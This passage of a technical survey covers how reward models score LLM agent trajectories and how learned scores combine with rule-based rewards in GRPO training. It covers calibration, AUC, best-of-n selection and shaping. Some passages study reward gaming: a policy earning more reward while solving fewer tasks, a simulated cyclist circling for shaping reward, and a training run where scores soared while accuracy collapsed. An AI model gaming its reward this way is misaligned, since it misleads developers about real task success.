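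DataPRM, a step-level model with four billion parameters, runs its own code to check the agent's work. It gives a step 1 if the step is correct, 0.5 if it contains a mistake that the agent can learn from and correct, and 0 if it contains a mistake that the agent cannot recover from. When DataPRM selected the best of 16 attempts on DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark, accuracy was 40.9%. Taking the most common answer gave 38.0%, and using a mathematical reward model with 72 billion parameters gave 29.1%.

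Qiu and colleagues then used DataPRM to train a seven-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO in groups of four. Half of the reward was the outcome, and the other half was the average of the step scores. DataPRM judges each step, but averaging removes the information about which step earned which score, so every token in the attempt receives the same advantage. The experiment therefore tests something closer to a holistic score than to step-level credit.

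The trained agent also beat an agent trained only on outcomes on two other data-analysis benchmarks, scoring 78.7% on DABench and 64.8% on TableBench. The outcome-only agent's reward stopped rising after about 200 steps, by which time its choices had become much less varied. The first agent kept more variety and continued to improve. Part of the reason may be that outcome rewards can't rank attempts that all get the same result, while an average of step scores can. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time gets the same result from every attempt in about a third of its groups of four. Qiu and colleagues did not train an agent on a graded rule, so the gain might come from finer grading in general.

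DataPRM's training set has more than 7,000 labelled examples, drawn from tasks on which a large model gave conflicting answers across four runs. Other language models labelled the steps, guided by examples that human experts had checked. In 100 spot checks, 86% of the labels were right. DataPRM also takes a lot of computation to run, because it investigates the agent's work before scoring it. Each verification uses about 21,500 tokens, three times as many as GenPRM, a larger model that only reads the work. Running the checks in parallel cut the time for each from 25 seconds to about 3.

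### Combining step votes with the outcome in OpenClaw-RL

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives each step its own reward. A language model reads an action and what happened next, such as a tool's output or a change on the screen, and votes for or against the action. The step's reward is the outcome of the whole attempt plus the average vote. If the outcome is 1 or 0 and votes are +1 or −1, a good step in a failed attempt gets 1 and a bad step in a successful attempt gets 0.

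These rewards need a baseline, so the method compares each step's reward with the rewards at the same step number in the other attempts. This is simple and works in any environment, but at the fifth step one agent may be finishing an easy part of the task while another has just reached a hard one. Part of the difference in their rewards then reflects their situations rather than their choices.

Wang and colleagues tested the combination on two kinds of agent. The first solved mathematics problems with tools. After 250 training steps, it scored 0.25 on the 2024 AIME, against 0.19 with outcome rewards alone, a difference of about two of the 30 problems. The second operated a computer through its screen and scored 0.33 after 120 steps, against 0.31 with outcome rewards alone. They evaluated the second agent on tasks it had trained on, so the small gain shows that it learned those tasks slightly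 better, but not that it can handle new ones.

The method needs no step labels because the judges are existing models that respond to a prompt, but it requires many judge calls. The screen agent could take up to 30 steps per attempt, and each step needed three votes, so an attempt could require up to 90 calls. One training step used 64 attempts and could therefore require up to 5,760 calls, while outcome rewards need 64 checks.

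### Turning written criticism into a training signal

A sentence such as "you should have checked the file first" is more specific than a low score, because it describes what the agent should have done. But GRPO requires numerical rewards. One solution is to let the agent read the criticism and try again, then reward the second attempt. In OpenClaw-RL's more direct method, a judge condenses the feedback into a hint, which the software adds to the agent's original prompt. The hint changes the probability the model assigns to each token of its old response. Training moves the policy, without the hint, towards these new probabilities, so the criticism provides a separate signal for each token.

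Useful hints are rarer than scores, because most results contain no correction. Wang and colleagues compared training on votes with training on hints, using simulated users who had simple preferences, such as a teacher who wanted friendly comments on homework. Satisfying the users took an average of 14.1 sessions with votes alone, 29.7 with hints alone and 10.3 with both. This shows that hints can add to votes, but it is weak evidence about long tasks, because the preferences were crude enough to check by looking for certain phrases or counting tokens.

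### Redistributing credit without a holistic score

Credit can also vary between steps without any learned reward. Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO), as Liu and colleagues describe it, finds points where several attempts at a task were in exactly the same state, then uses only the attempts' outcomes to assign credit for what the agent did next. If four attempts reach the same page of search results in an online shop, those that choose the right product there get more credit for that step than those that don't. In their tests, GiGPO succeeded on 84.1% of WebShop tasks, compared with 80.1% for GRPO, but the two were almost level on VisualSokoban, at 85.9% and 85.6%.

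This method is limited in open-ended work because different attempts rarely reach the same state. Zhong and colleagues tested a related method, G2PO, on office tasks and simulated apps. G2PO joins all the attempts at a task into one graph of shared states. On average, it scored 5.8 points lower than GRPO with the smaller of the two model sizes they trained and 1.5 points lower with the larger.

Their own method, ProCAP, uses a language model as a judge that assigns labels instead of scores. The judge reads each turn with up to five earlier ones and labels it on three questions: whether it respected the task's requirements, whether it used the available information properly, and whether it made progress. Fixed rules convert the labels into credit. Progress adds 0.5 and good use of information adds 0.3, while misusing information or losing progress subtracts 0.6. The rules combine only the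 largest gain and the largest loss, so that one good action does not count twice. In the playlist example, the correct deletion adds 0.5 and the forgotten second playlist subtracts 0.6, for a total of −0.1. Violating a core requirement sets the credit at −0.9 regardless of what else the turn achieved.

ProCAP subtracts the group's average credit from each turn's credit and adds the difference to GRPO's advantage. Turns in the same attempt can then have different advantages, and the agent can still learn from a group in which every attempt failed. Across three benchmarks, ProCAP raised the average score from plain GRPO's 46.3 to 50.4 for a model with four billion parameters, and from 55.2 to 65.1 for one with nine billion. TRIAGE, which uses the same judge but gives each turn only one label, scored 44.5 and 59.7, worse than plain GRPO for the smaller model and better for the larger. This suggests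 that step credit from a judge does not always improve results. The judge's labels agreed with reference labels 74% of the time, but the reference labels came from another AI system, so the judge's true error rate is uncertain.

### When no single step is wrong

Step-level credit works best when someone can identify the step that went wrong. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* tests how well language models find the first error in an agent's trajectory. The model with the best average found it in 49.1% of cases, up from 43.7% before training. With the same training method, the model became very good at finding errors in mathematical solutions, scoring 85.2 out of 100 on a different measure.

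This is partly because an agent can fail without taking any clearly invalid step. It may leave out a necessary action, stop before it has enough evidence, or explore at length without making progress. The agent that answered "Cannikin" had searched for the right encyclopaedia entry but never opened it. The search was sensible, and the later steps followed from the figure it took from the snippets. A step-level model has to penalise one of these steps for the missing check or spread the penalty among them. A model that scores the whole trajectory can penalise the omission without deciding at which step the agent should have opened the entry.

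## How a reward model learns to score a whole trajectory

A model that scores whole trajectories needs labelled examples, or at least instructions, and these determine what its score means. Developers can ask a stronger model to rate each trajectory, write a rubric for a judge to apply, or run tests and train a model to predict the result. All three approaches produce a number between 0 and 1, but a score of 0.7 could reflect the stronger model's rating, how well the trajectory meets the rubric, or the predicted chance that it passes the tests.

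### Agent-RRM: learning another model's opinion

Fan and colleagues built their Agent Reasoning Reward Model, or Agent-RRM, from Qwen3-8B, which they also trained as an agent. They took questions from their pool of 709,000 and collected trajectories from eight models, ranging from search agents with seven billion parameters to DeepSeek-V3.1. They used a variety of models to expose the reward model to many kinds of mistakes.

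GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI, then labelled each trajectory. It was instructed to analyse the agent's reasoning and tool use, write a short critique that the agent could act on, and give a score from 0, for completely wrong or harmful reasoning, to 1, for flawless reasoning with well-justified tool calls. It was told to look for faults such as skipping a necessary tool call, repeating a call for no new purpose, inventing file names and relying on unchecked guesses. It was also told not to reveal the correct answer, but the instructions don't show whether it had one. If it did, its scores may partly reflect whether the agent's answer was correct.

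Fan and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning on 28,000 labelled trajectories to teach Qwen3-8B to write the analysis, critique and score itself. They then trained it with GRPO on a set of 90,000 to improve its reasoning and calibrate its scores. The January 2026 version of their paper does not define the reward for this second stage, even in the appendix. This gap is important because a reward for matching GPT-OSS-120B's scores would make Agent-RRM a smaller copy of that model, whereas a reward for telling right answers from wrong ones would tie its scores to correctness.

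*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) does state the reward for a comparable model, which earns +1 for picking the correct response and −1 otherwise. That rule trains a model to choose between responses, so it would not teach Agent-RRM what score to give a single trajectory.

Agent-RRM scores a trajectory without a reference answer, so developers can also use it on open-ended tasks that have no answer to check. In one example from the paper, the "Cannikin" trajectory, it flagged that the agent had assumed a yield of five megatons without ever opening the Britannica page.

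The other example is a school mathematics question about four painters who work 3/8 of every day for three weeks. Each painter works 9 × 21 = 189 hours, but the agent divided this by four and answered 47.25. Agent-RRM's critique missed the mistaken division and flagged only a Python call as wasted because it lacked a print statement. Fan and colleagues still present the example as a success because the agent answered correctly on its second attempt. Agent-RRM bases its scores on the same kind of analysis, so the scores can miss such errors too.

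### Orchard: scoring against a rubric

*Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a project led by Microsoft Research, trains agents to repair bugs in real software. One of its rewards comes from a language-model judge that follows a rubric. The rubric has one dimension for the fix and six for how well the agent checked its own work. The judge scores each dimension from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the reward is the weighted average of these scores.

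The last two columns below give made-up scores for two agents. The first fixes the bug but submits the patch without running anything. The second tests its work carefully, but its patch is wrong because it misunderstood part of the problem.

| Dimension | Question for the judge | Weight | Correct fix, no checks | Wrong fix, careful checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix quality | Is the patch small and aimed at the root cause? | 0.15 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
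| Relevance | Do the agent's own tests reproduce the reported bug? | 0.18 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Coverage | Do they include edge cases? | 0.12 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Rigour | Do they check exact results? | 0.15 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Discriminativeness | Would a wrong patch fail them? | 0.14 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Regression guard | Did the agent check that existing features still work? | 0.12 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Integrity | Did the agent run real checks and act on failures? | 0.14 | 0 | 1.0 |
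| Weighted average | | | 0.15 | 0.675 |

The agent with the wrong patch scores more than four times as high because Peng and colleagues want the rubric to reward careful checking. They already have a pass-or-fail reward from the official tests, which don't measure that.

The judge reads the bug report, the agent's reasoning and commands at each step, and the final patch. The software cuts the middle of long tool outputs to preserve test summaries. Where possible, the judge also sees the names of the official tests and a correct patch, both hidden from the agent. It may use them only to assess how relevant the agent's tests are, how much they cover, and how well they distinguish correct code from faulty code. It must not penalise a fix for differing from the correct patch.

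Peng and colleagues tell the judge to score as independently as possible of whether the official tests passed. An error message should not lower the score by itself, because agents run into many harmless errors while exploring, but the judge should penalise an agent for ignoring an error or submitting despite it. This independence can only be partial, because a judge that has seen a correct patch can often tell whether the agent's patch is right, and a patch that fixes the root cause is more likely to pass.

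### SWE-RM: predicting the test result

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) also study software repair in *SWE-RM*, but they train a reward model to predict whether the agent succeeded. They ran Claude Sonnet 4 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, Flash and the larger Max, on tasks from about 170 code repositories. They kept about 100,000 of more than 400,000 trajectories after removing incomplete attempts and faulty tool calls.

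The labels come from tests that fail on the original program and should pass once the agent has fixed the bug. These labels don't depend on anyone's opinion of the work, but some tests are too strict, and others check things unrelated to the reported bug. Shum and colleagues discarded tasks that no attempt solved, since many of these have unfair tests or vague descriptions. They expect a large and varied dataset to compensate for the remaining errors. That is reasonable for random errors, but a model will learn any error that recurs in the same kind of task.

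SWE-RM starts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only about three billion for each token. It reads the whole trajectory and the patch, then answers YES or NO to the question of whether the agent resolved the request. It writes no analysis. The score comes from the probabilities it assigns to the two answers:

score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

If YES has a probability of 0.60 and NO has 0.20, the score is 0.75.

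The training method is ordinary next-token prediction, which is why the score can serve as a probability of success. Suppose that 70 of 100 trajectories passed their tests and the model cannot tell the 100 apart. If it gives YES a probability of q and NO the rest, its average loss is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

This is smallest when q is 0.7, so training moves the score towards the actual success rate.

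### What a score of 0.7 means

A score of 0.7 from SWE-RM is a prediction that about 70% of such trajectories will pass the tests, and developers can check this prediction. The same score from Agent-RRM is roughly an estimate of how highly GPT-OSS-120B would rate the reasoning, although the undefined second stage of training may have changed this. A 0.7 from Orchard's judge means the agent earned 70% of the available credit under the rubric. Neither the Agent-RRM score nor the Orchard score implies that 70% of such attempts succeed. An agent that correctly fixes a bug without testing anything should get a high score from SWE-RM and a low one from Orchard's judge.

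SWE-RM estimates a result that tests measure directly. If the tests are reliable, it mainly helps by ranking attempts with the same result by how closely they resemble successful ones. It can also replace missing tests. Scoring the quality of the work instead can add information that test results don't contain, such as whether the agent guessed. But that score is harder to verify, because developers have no objective measure of good work to compare it with.

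### Measuring order and calibration

A reward model that predicts the probability of success can err by scoring a failed trajectory above a successful one, or by ranking trajectories correctly but giving them probabilities that are too high or too low.

The usual measure of how well a reward model ranks trajectories is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen successful trajectory scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. Perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give about 0.5.

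Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far the scores are from actual success rates. It sorts trajectories into bins by score, usually ten, and compares the average score in each bin with the success rate there:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of trajectories in the bin) × |success rate − average score|

Suppose a reward model scores five trajectories at 0.9, of which three succeed, and another five at 0.2, of which one succeeds. Each group of five forms a bin. The success rate in the first bin is 60%, so the score is off by 0.3. In the second bin it is 20%, which matches the score. Each bin holds half the trajectories, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

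The four successes and six failures form 24 success-failure pairs. The success has the higher score in 12 pairs, the same score in 10 and the lower score in 2. Ties count as half, so the AUC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71. Changing every 0.9 to 0.6 would reduce the ECE to zero without affecting the AUC, because the trajectories would stay in the same order.

Shum and colleagues tested SWE-RM on SWE-bench Verified, using 32 attempts at each of its 500 real, human-checked software problems. On attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.047, so its predicted probabilities were close to the actual success rates. However, its AUC was 0.768, meaning that when a successful attempt was paired with a failed one, it ranked the failed one higher about 23% of the time.

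Both figures pool attempts at different tasks, whereas GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so they can make a reward model look more useful than it is. Suppose an agent solves half of its tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A reward model that recognises only which tasks are easy could give 0.9 to every attempt at an easy task and 0.1 to every attempt at a hard one. Its ECE would be zero and its AUC would be 0.90, but all attempts at the same task would get the same score, so the scores would give GRPO no training signal.

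This example also contradicts Shum and colleagues' theoretical argument for calibration. They claim that, in a simple form of reinforcement learning, a perfectly calibrated score changes the policy in the same way on average as the true results would. The score in the example is perfectly calibrated but gives the policy no direction. Calibration is useful only if the score also distinguishes between attempts at the same task, which developers could check by computing AUC separately for each task.

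### How the training data affect the score

Shum and colleagues found that calibration requires a lot of data. With 500 training examples, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.481, about seven times the error with 100,000. A constant score of 0.5 would have a lower ECE, about 0.02 for Qwen3-Coder-Flash, which solves 51.6% of the tasks, and 0.17 for Max, which solves 67.0%.

More data also helped with best-of-n selection, in which the agent makes n attempts and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Reward models trained on more than 20,000 examples generally made better choices as n grew. With fewer than 5,000, the success rate could fall as n grew, because each extra attempt added another chance that a failed attempt would get a mistakenly high score. Beyond 25,000 examples, selection improved little, although the scores continued to separate successes from failures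 more clearly.

The researchers also varied the ratio of successes to failures while keeping the amount of data fixed. In the results below, "best of 32" is the success rate when the reward model chose one of 32 attempts.

| Successes to failures | ECE: Flash | ECE: Max | AUC: Flash | AUC: Max | Best of 32: Flash | Best of 32: Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.080 | 0.121 | 0.805 | 0.755 | 62.0% | 71.0% |
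| 1:1 | 0.132 | 0.157 | 0.782 | 0.734 | 60.8% | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.235 | 0.371 | 0.789 | 0.736 | 61.0% | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.185 | 0.299 | 0.789 | 0.742 | 61.6% | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.349 | 0.541 | 0.778 | 0.738 | 60.2% | 70.6% |

The ratio had a large effect on calibration and a small one on ranking. A likely reason is that the reward model learns how common success is in its training data. With one success for every eight failures, it learns to predict an 11% chance of success, but Max succeeds about 67% of the time. If the reward model's average score stayed near 0.11, the ECE would be about 0.56, close to the measured 0.541.

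Shum and colleagues chose a ratio of 2:1, which was best on every measure for Flash. For Max, 1:4 did better at selection by four tasks out of 500. If the explanation above is right, the best ratio for calibration depends on how often the agent succeeds. That rate changes during training, so scores that start out well calibrated may not stay that way.

The reward model's performance also depended on which agent produced its training trajectories. For Flash, training on Claude's attempts as well as Flash's own lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.148 to 0.033. The mixture gave the best AUC for both Flash and Max, although training on Max's attempts alone gave slightly better calibration for Max.

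A reward model's context window must also be long enough to hold the whole trajectory. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, common in earlier reward models for software repair, the model could score only 12.5% of the trajectories, and the attempts it chose from 32 by Max succeeded 67.4% of the time, barely better than a single attempt. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, it could score 99.5% of them, and the success rate rose to 73.0%. Doubling that limit raised the rate to 74.4%. This last gain amounts to seven tasks and may partly be chance, since the longer limit let the model score only another 0.5% of the trajectories.

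### Why picking the best attempt tests less than training does

Best-of-n selection can improve results without changing the agent. Peng and colleagues trained a separate four-billion-parameter model to predict success, using trajectories from 20 earlier experiments. Using its predictions to choose among six attempts by a new agent raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 69.7% to 73.0%. At least one of the six attempts succeeded on 82.4% of tasks, so perfect selection would have gained 12.7 percentage points instead of 3.3.

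Developers often compare reward models with this kind of test, but it checks only whether the top-scoring attempt succeeded, while GRPO uses every score in the group. In the made-up group below, a reliable and an unreliable reward model both give the same successful attempt the highest score.

| Attempt | Result | Reliable model: score | Advantage | Unreliable model: score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
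| 1 | success | 0.9 | +1.13 | 0.9 | +0.88 |
| 2 | success | 0.8 | +0.85 | 0.1 | −1.69 |
| 3 | failure | 0.2 | −0.85 | 0.8 | +0.56 |
| 4 | failure | 0.1 | −1.13 | 0.7 | +0.24 |

The two models would score the same under best-of-n selection. But training on the unreliable model's scores would reinforce both failures and discourage the second success more strongly than any other trajectory in the group.

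Shum and colleagues compared two early reward models. Selection with the first raised the success rate by 4.7 points and selection with the second by 4.5, but the first model's AUC was 0.095 higher and its calibration error was about a third of the second's. When the researchers used the models as rewards, training improved steadily with the first and collapsed with the second. Selection results can therefore be misleading about how well a model will work as a reward. The comparison doesn't show whether ranking or calibration made the difference, because the second model was worse at both.

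A good AUC does not guarantee good selection either. On attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, an earlier reward model from the SWE-Gym project had an AUC of 0.776, close to SWE-RM's 0.783. But selecting attempts with SWE-RM gave a success rate of 62.0%, while selecting with the SWE-Gym model gave 51.2%, slightly below the 51.6% for a single attempt. The SWE-Gym model's 32,000-token limit may explain much of the difference in success rates.

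Calibration doesn't affect selection as long as the order of the scores stays the same. It can affect training, because GRPO's advantages depend on the gaps between scores. *R3* (2025) attributes weak results from GRPO partly to poor calibration in reward models that generate text. In its experiments, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse responses, without calculating advantages, generally did better. But errors that rescale or shift all the scores in a group equally don't affect GRPO. Scale does matter when developers add the scores to a pass-or-fail reward, because it determines how much each part counts.

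Training also changes the attempts the reward model judges. In a selection test, a fixed agent produces all the attempts. If one in a thousand is a certain kind of failure that the reward model scores too highly, only about 3% of sets of 32 attempts will contain one. In training, each high score makes the agent more likely to repeat that kind of failure, so it can become common.

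## How the learned score is combined with the rule-based reward

A learned score can be wrong, so developers often keep the rule-based reward and use the score to supplement it. The simplest way to combine them is to add them, with a weight that limits how much the score counts. In GRPO, however, that weight has no effect in groups where all attempts pass or all fail.

### Adding the two rewards

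Fan and colleagues add the score from Agent-RRM to a check of the final answer:

R = R_rule + λ × R_model

The total reward is R_rule + λR_model. R_rule is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, R_model is the reward model's score between 0 and 1, and λ is 0.3, from the middle of the range that worked best in tests. A correct attempt therefore receives between 1 and 1.3, and a wrong one between 0 and 0.3. Even if the reward model scores the wrong attempt higher, the correct one receives at least 0.7 more in total.

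A correct attempt always outranks a wrong one if λ times the width of the score's range is smaller than the gap between the rule-based rewards for success and failure. With a score from 0 to 1 and a pass-or-fail check, any λ below 1 is enough. If the score is unbounded, no positive λ can guarantee this order.

Shum and colleagues give the score from SWE-RM a weight of 1 and distinguish three results:

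- score + 1 if the agent resolved the issue
- score − 0.5 if the agent did not finish
- score + 0 otherwise

A resolved attempt earns between 1 and 2, and a finished but failed one earns between 0 and 1. SWE-RM's scores never quite reach 0 or 1, so a resolved attempt always earns more than a finished failure, though the gap can be small. A resolved attempt with a score of 0.05 earns 1.05, while a finished failure with a score of 0.95 earns 0.95. An unfinished attempt, however, can earn more than a finished failure. With a score of 0.9 it earns 0.4, twice as much as a finished failure with a score of 0.2.

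Even when every correct attempt gets a higher reward than every incorrect one, GRPO can still reinforce incorrect attempts, because it compares each reward with the group's average. The table gives the advantages for a made-up group of eight attempts, only one of which is correct.

| Attempt | Rule alone | λ = 0.3 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, score 0.8 | +2.65 | +2.60 | +2.40 |
| Failure, score 0.9 | −0.38 | +0.09 | +0.75 |
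| Each of six failures, score 0.2 | −0.38 | −0.45 | −0.53 |

With either weight, training now reinforces one of the failures. This is the intended benefit if that attempt was a near miss, but a mistake if the reward model overrated it. On easy tasks, training can instead discourage a success. If six successes score 0.9, while a seventh success and the only failure each score 0.2, the seventh success has an advantage of −0.08 at λ = 0.3. That is reasonable for a lucky guess, but not for a sound solution that the reward model underrated.

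### When every attempt has the same result

Suppose that all the attempts in a group have the same rule-based reward, c. If s is an attempt's learned score, its total reward is c + λs. The group's mean reward is c + λ × mean(s), and the standard deviation is λ × std(s). The advantage is then

A = (c + λs − c − λ × mean(s)) / (λ × std(s)) = (s − mean(s)) / std(s)

Both c and λ have disappeared, so the learned score alone sets the advantages.

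For example, suppose eight attempts all fail, with scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.071. The two lowest attempts have an advantage of −1.41, the two highest have +1.41, and the rest have 0. These advantages are the same for λ = 0.3, λ = 0.01 or any other positive λ. This follows from the two formulas, but Fan and colleagues do not report it. Software usually adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so an extremely small λ would change the advantages.

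The resulting advantages are large. When half of a group succeeds, a pass-or-fail reward gives each success an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. In the group of eight failures, an attempt that scores just 0.1 above the average gets an advantage greater than +1. In the half-successful group, with λ at 0.3, the same 0.1 would change an attempt's advantage by only about 0.06.

On hard tasks, the learned score's influence on training depends more on the agent's success rate than on λ, which developers might think of as a measure of how far they trust the reward model. At a success rate of 5%, about 66% of groups of eight contain only failures, and all the learning from those groups comes from the learned score. At 25%, the share of all-failure groups is about 10%. Decaying λ during training does not weaken the score's effect in these groups until λ reaches zero, when their advantages suddenly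 drop to zero.

The same holds for Shum and colleagues' reward when every attempt in a group falls into the same one of their three result categories. They train with Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which is related to GRPO and also divides by the group's standard deviation.

One way to avoid the problem is to discard groups whose rewards are all identical. The Shanghai AI Laboratory does this in the reasoning stage of training its scientific agent model, and samples new groups to replace them (*Intern-S2-Preview*, 2026). Adding a learned score makes identical rewards rare, so the filter would have to use only the rule-based results. It would then also remove groups in which every attempt failed, which the learned score was supposed to make useful.

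### Trading success for a better score

The average combined reward of a policy is

success rate + λ × average score

Suppose that policy A succeeds 60% of the time with an average score of 0.4, and policy B succeeds 50% of the time with an average score of 0.8. With the score weighted by λ = 0.3, A's average reward is 0.60 + 0.12 = 0.72 and B's is 0.50 + 0.24 = 0.74. B has the higher average reward although it solves fewer tasks, because its higher score adds 0.12 and its lower success rate subtracts only 0.10. This happens even though every correct attempt receives a higher reward than every wrong one.

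At λ = 0.3, raising the average score by 0.1 adds as much to the combined reward as raising the success rate by three percentage points. With a weight of 1, as in Shum and colleagues' reward, it adds as much as raising the success rate by ten points. Because average scores can differ by at most 1, the policy with the highest combined reward at λ = 0.3 can be at most 30 percentage points less successful than the most successful policy available.

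The learned score is more likely to conflict with the rule-based reward when it can easily rise without more success. If the score were a perfectly calibrated probability of success for two policies being compared, each policy's average score would equal its success rate, and the conflict would disappear. SWE-RM is designed to produce this kind of score, though its calibration may not hold as the agent changes. Agent-RRM rates reasoning and tool use, which can improve while success falls. For example, an agent might check every source so carefully that it runs out of steps before it answers.

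GRPO rescales the rewards in each group, so it does not maximise this simple average. On tasks that the agent always fails, the agent learns from the score alone. GRPO can therefore favour high scores more strongly than the formula suggests.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Researchers studied this problem long before language models became agents. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) discusses a simulated cyclist that earned extra reward for moving towards its destination. It learned to ride in small circles near the start, because it gained reward while approaching the destination and lost none while riding away.

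Their solution, potential-based shaping, gives each situation a number called its potential, Φ, and pays the agent for changes in it:

extra reward = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s and s′ are the situations before and after a step, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Ng, Harada and Russell prove that these extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged, and that no other kind of extra reward for moving between situations can guarantee this in every environment.

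The reason is easiest to see when γ is 1 and the potential is 0 once the task is over. The extra rewards then add up to

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (0 − Φ_last) = −Φ₀

Every potential except the first cancels out, and the first is the same for every attempt at a task. A cyclist who rides in a circle now earns no reward for it, because they return to the potential they started with.

For the Tunguska question, the potential could be an estimate of the agent's chance of success. Suppose it is 0.25 at the start, 0.30 after the agent finds the right article, and 0.50 after it opens the encyclopaedia entry. The agent earns 0.05 and then 0.20, and loses 0.50 when it finishes. These extra rewards total −0.25, the same as for an agent that gives up immediately. They give earlier feedback on which steps helped, but they add the same total to every attempt, so they don't favour one attempt over another.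 An inaccurate potential can slow learning, but it cannot change which policy is best.

A quality score at the end of a task has no such guarantee. The score differs between attempts and nothing cancels it, so it can change which policy receives the most reward, as it did for A and B.

Potential-based shaping has no effect in GRPO if developers add up the extra rewards to get one number per attempt, because every attempt at the task receives the same −Φ₀, which disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean. It can help only if each step has its own advantage. AgentPRM's progress scores cancel in the same way and redistribute credit within an attempt. A holistic score can rank eight failed attempts only because it changes their totals, which the shaping guarantee rules out.

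The guarantee also doesn't cover how good a policy an agent will reach with limited training. A score that changes which policy is best may still help an agent solve more tasks in practice.

### Confining the score to a narrow range

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, let the rule decide which range of rewards an attempt falls into, and the learned score decide where in that range it falls. Their method, HERO, separates the correct attempts in a group from the wrong ones and rescales the scores within each set:

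m = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

- reward for a wrong attempt: −α + 2α × m
- reward for a correct attempt: 1 − β + 2β × m

For problems with easily checked answers, α and β are both 0.05, so wrong attempts receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and correct ones between 0.95 and 1.05. For problems whose answers are harder to check, Tao and colleagues double both values so that the learned score has more effect on the reward.

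The rule-based reward takes priority over the learned score because rejecting a correct answer is a safer mistake than accepting a wrong one. On 750 answers to hard-to-check problems, the main rule accepted no wrong answers but recognised only 68.4% of the correct ones. The learned reward model AceMath-7B-RM, at its most lenient setting, recognised 91.7% of the correct answers but also accepted 46.4% of the wrong ones.

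Tao and colleagues tested HERO on single answers to math problems rather than on agents' trajectories. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,000 problems with checkable answers, sampling eight answers per problem. The table compares the model's accuracy on four benchmarks with checkable answers and on HardVerify-Math, whose answers are hard to check.

| Reward during training | Four checkable benchmarks | HardVerify-Math |
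|---|---|---|
| Learned score only | 56.4% | 57.2% |
| Rule only | 58.3% | 61.0% |
| Best weighted sum of the two | 58.7% | 61.4% |
| HERO without extra weighting of prompts | 60.8% | 69.4% |
| Full HERO | 62.0% | 73.2% |

The best weighted sum used equal weights and was barely better than the rule alone. A weight of 0.9 on the rule gave 55.9% and 60.4%, which were worse than the results with the rule alone. How developers combine the rewards can therefore matter more than whether they include a learned score.

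AceMath's scores have no fixed range, while Agent-RRM's stay between 0 and 1, so this comparison isn't direct evidence against Fan and colleagues' formula. In one run on hard-to-check problems that used only the learned score, the average score rose from below 5 to above 40, while accuracy on a standard mathematics benchmark fell from about 75% to almost zero. When scores vary this much, a ten-point difference outweighs the reward for a correct answer even if the score's weight is only 0.1.

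Tao and colleagues also measured AUC separately for each mixed group. The average was 0.79 and the median 0.92, though about 14% of groups were close to chance. These figures measure how well the score separates correct answers from wrong ones, but HERO uses the rule for that. It uses the score to rank answers that got the same result from the rule, which AUC doesn't measure. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which HERO graded only the wrong answers and gave every correct one the same reward. This raised accuracy from 59.4% to 61.4% on the checkable benchmarks and from 62.2% to 68.4% on the harder problems, and it helped more than grading the correct answers.

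HERO's narrow ranges do not solve the problem of uniform groups if GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The eight failures with scores from 0.1 to 0.3 would get rewards of −0.05, 0 and 0.05, but their advantages would still be −1.41, 0 and +1.41. The advantages would be the same even if the scores differed by a thousandth as much, because HERO always stretches the scores to fill the range.

Full HERO also multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by a weight between 0.4 and 3, which is larger when the learned scores vary more. If GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, this weight cancels, just as λ does. It can have an effect only if the software applies it after the division or skips the division. The paper calls the technique advantage reweighting, but its formula applies the weight to the reward. The improvement from 60.8% to 62.0% is therefore hard to interpret.

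### Rewarding good work only in successful attempts

Another approach counts the quality of the work only when the result is right. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to train reward models that compare two responses and explain their choice. Guessing is a serious problem here because a model that guesses is right half the time. Even strong models often justified the correct choice with a flawed critique, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 34%.

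Wang and colleagues give a reward of −1 for badly formatted output, 0 for a wrong choice, and 1 + λ × R_process for a correct one. R_process is 1 if the critique makes much the same main points as a human's and 0 otherwise. They give wrong choices no credit because, in their data, a wrong choice almost always came with a flawed critique.

The paper reports an average accuracy of 64.8% over seven benchmarks with this rule, 62.8% when wrong choices could also earn credit for their critiques, and 61.6% with no credit for critiques. The last two averages are correct, but the seven results listed for this rule average 63.4%. Withholding credit from wrong choices therefore gained about 0.6 points, not 2, and it lowered accuracy on two of the seven benchmarks. It may matter more in longer training, since critique quality stopped improving or declined later on when wrong choices could earn credit.

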